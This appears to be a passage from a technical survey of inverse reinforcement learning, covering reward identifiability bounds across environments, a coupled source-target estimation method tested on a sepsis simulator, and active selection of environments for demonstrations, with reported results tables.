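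Both guarantees are far too loose to use as numerical predictions. With Shannon entropy, which the earlier examples use, the constant in the first guarantee grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ). For two actions, rewards of size up to 1, entropy weight 1 and γ = 0.9, the product of just two of its factors is about 2 × 10¹². Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that the bounds describe the worst case, and that Tsallis entropy, another measure of randomness, avoids the exponential growth. The angles are still useful for comparing environments. They can be computed from the transition matrices, and the error in their sines is at most proportional to the error in those matrices.

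The paper also gives an algorithm that trains a policy on the current reward in each environment, then raises the reward of state-action pairs that the experts visit more often than these policies do and lowers it for pairs that the experts visit less often. With K experts, the number of demonstrations it needs from each grows in proportion to K/ε̂².

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this in a gridworld where wind sometimes pushed the agent an extra step, north for one expert and east for the other. They varied the wind's probability from 1% to 100% and the number of demonstrations from a thousand to a million. More frequent wind increased the second angle, brought the learned reward closer to the true one, and improved transfer to a south wind and to a windless grid with reassigned buttons.

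### May 2026: estimating the reward and the new policy together

Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a single source environment with expert demonstrations and a target environment with recorded transitions but no recorded rewards. The two environments may differ in transitions, discount factors and entropy weights.

They generalise the economists' anchor action rather than try to resolve the ambiguity in the reward. The user states the average reward in each state under some chosen "anchor" policy. In a medical setting, for example, the user might assume that giving no treatment always earns zero. A wrong anchor undoes the benefit of learning a reward. In the original two-room example, assuming that "stay" earns 0 in both rooms gives exactly the shaped reward from the first table, which sends the agent to the wrong room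 once the wires are swapped.

Given a correct anchor, the usual modular approach estimates the reward from the source data, then treats it as known when solving the target problem. Any misfit left in the first stage directly enters the target's reward. Hao and colleagues instead solve the source and target Bellman equations together as a minimax problem. One set of functions represents the values in the two environments, and another detects where those values violate the equations. They prove that in this coupled version, a small misfit in the source equations has no first-order effect on the target's values. Errors from estimating the transitions remain in both versions.

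The user needs samples from both environments but doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. The source data must cover the states and actions that matter in the target, and the chosen function classes must contain the true solutions. Under these conditions, the bound on the final policy's loss shrinks in proportion to the inverse fourth root of the amount of data, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data. Hao and colleagues don't claim that the coupled method always performs better, because its larger joint problem introduces estimation difficulties of its own.

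They tested both methods in a sepsis simulator with 128 states and 8 treatment choices. With 2,500 source episodes, 25,000 target episodes and a target entropy weight of 0.05, the results were:

| Method | Error in state values (mean square) | Error in reward (mean square) | Loss of the final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | 83.38 | 5.63 | 0.171 |
| Coupled | 6.74 | 4.76 | 0.168 |
| Coupled, starting from the modular solution | 6.42 | 18.62 | 0.168 |

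Coupling greatly improved the estimated values but reduced the policy's loss by only about 2%. In the last two rows, the two policies did equally well even though one method's reward error was almost four times the other's, so successful transfer is weak evidence that the recovered reward is accurate.

### November 2026: choosing which environments to observe

Demonstrations are often hard to collect, but the environment may be easy to change. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change an object's mass or friction, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let the learner choose which environment from a finite list to watch the expert in next. Amin and Singh had also let the learner choose, but they assumed that each choice revealed the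 expert's whole policy.

The method starts with a warm-up phase, in which the learner goes through the environments in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. The learner then always picks the environment from which it can still learn the most about the reward. To find this environment, it calculates how strongly the expert's behaviour in each one would respond to small changes in the reward, and compares this with the information it has already collected about the same changes.

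Villin and colleagues assume a soft-optimal expert with a known entropy weight, a task of known length and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. They bound the worst loss over all environments on the list. After a long enough warm-up that uses at most half the budget, this loss falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors. The rate depends on how many independent features of the reward the environments can reveal, but not on the number of environments. For environments not on the list, the bound has an extra term for reward changes that no listed environment can reveal. More demonstrations don't reduce this term, but it disappears if the listed environments together determine the reward up to a constant.

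To use the method, the learner must be able to simulate every environment on the list and compute an optimal policy in each. The experiments therefore used small environments with known transitions. In one set, the learner had ten randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions, and the reward could be any function of state and action. After 100 demonstrations, Villin and colleagues measured the worst loss over 1,000 new environments. The "evenly different" column is for lists where all pairs of environments differed by similar amounts, and the "unevenly different" column is for lists where some were much more alike than others:

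| Method | Evenly different (loss × 100) | Unevenly different (loss × 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Expert's actions copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Variety mattered more than selection when the environments were about equally different from one another, because taking turns among them did almost as well as actively choosing them. Active choice helped much more when some environments were nearly redundant. A reward learned in a single environment transferred worse than a policy that directly copied the expert's actions, so a learned reward doesn't always transfer better than a policy. The result isn't evidence against the state-only rewards that Fu and colleagues used, because this reward could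 depend on the action.

The version without a warm-up did best in both columns, although the guarantee doesn't cover it. It also did best in a test with 100 random mazes, where 20 demonstrations gave the same worst-case loss as 100 demonstrations spread evenly over the mazes. The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert that can't reach any goal moves at random, which shows that every cell it can reach has the same reward.
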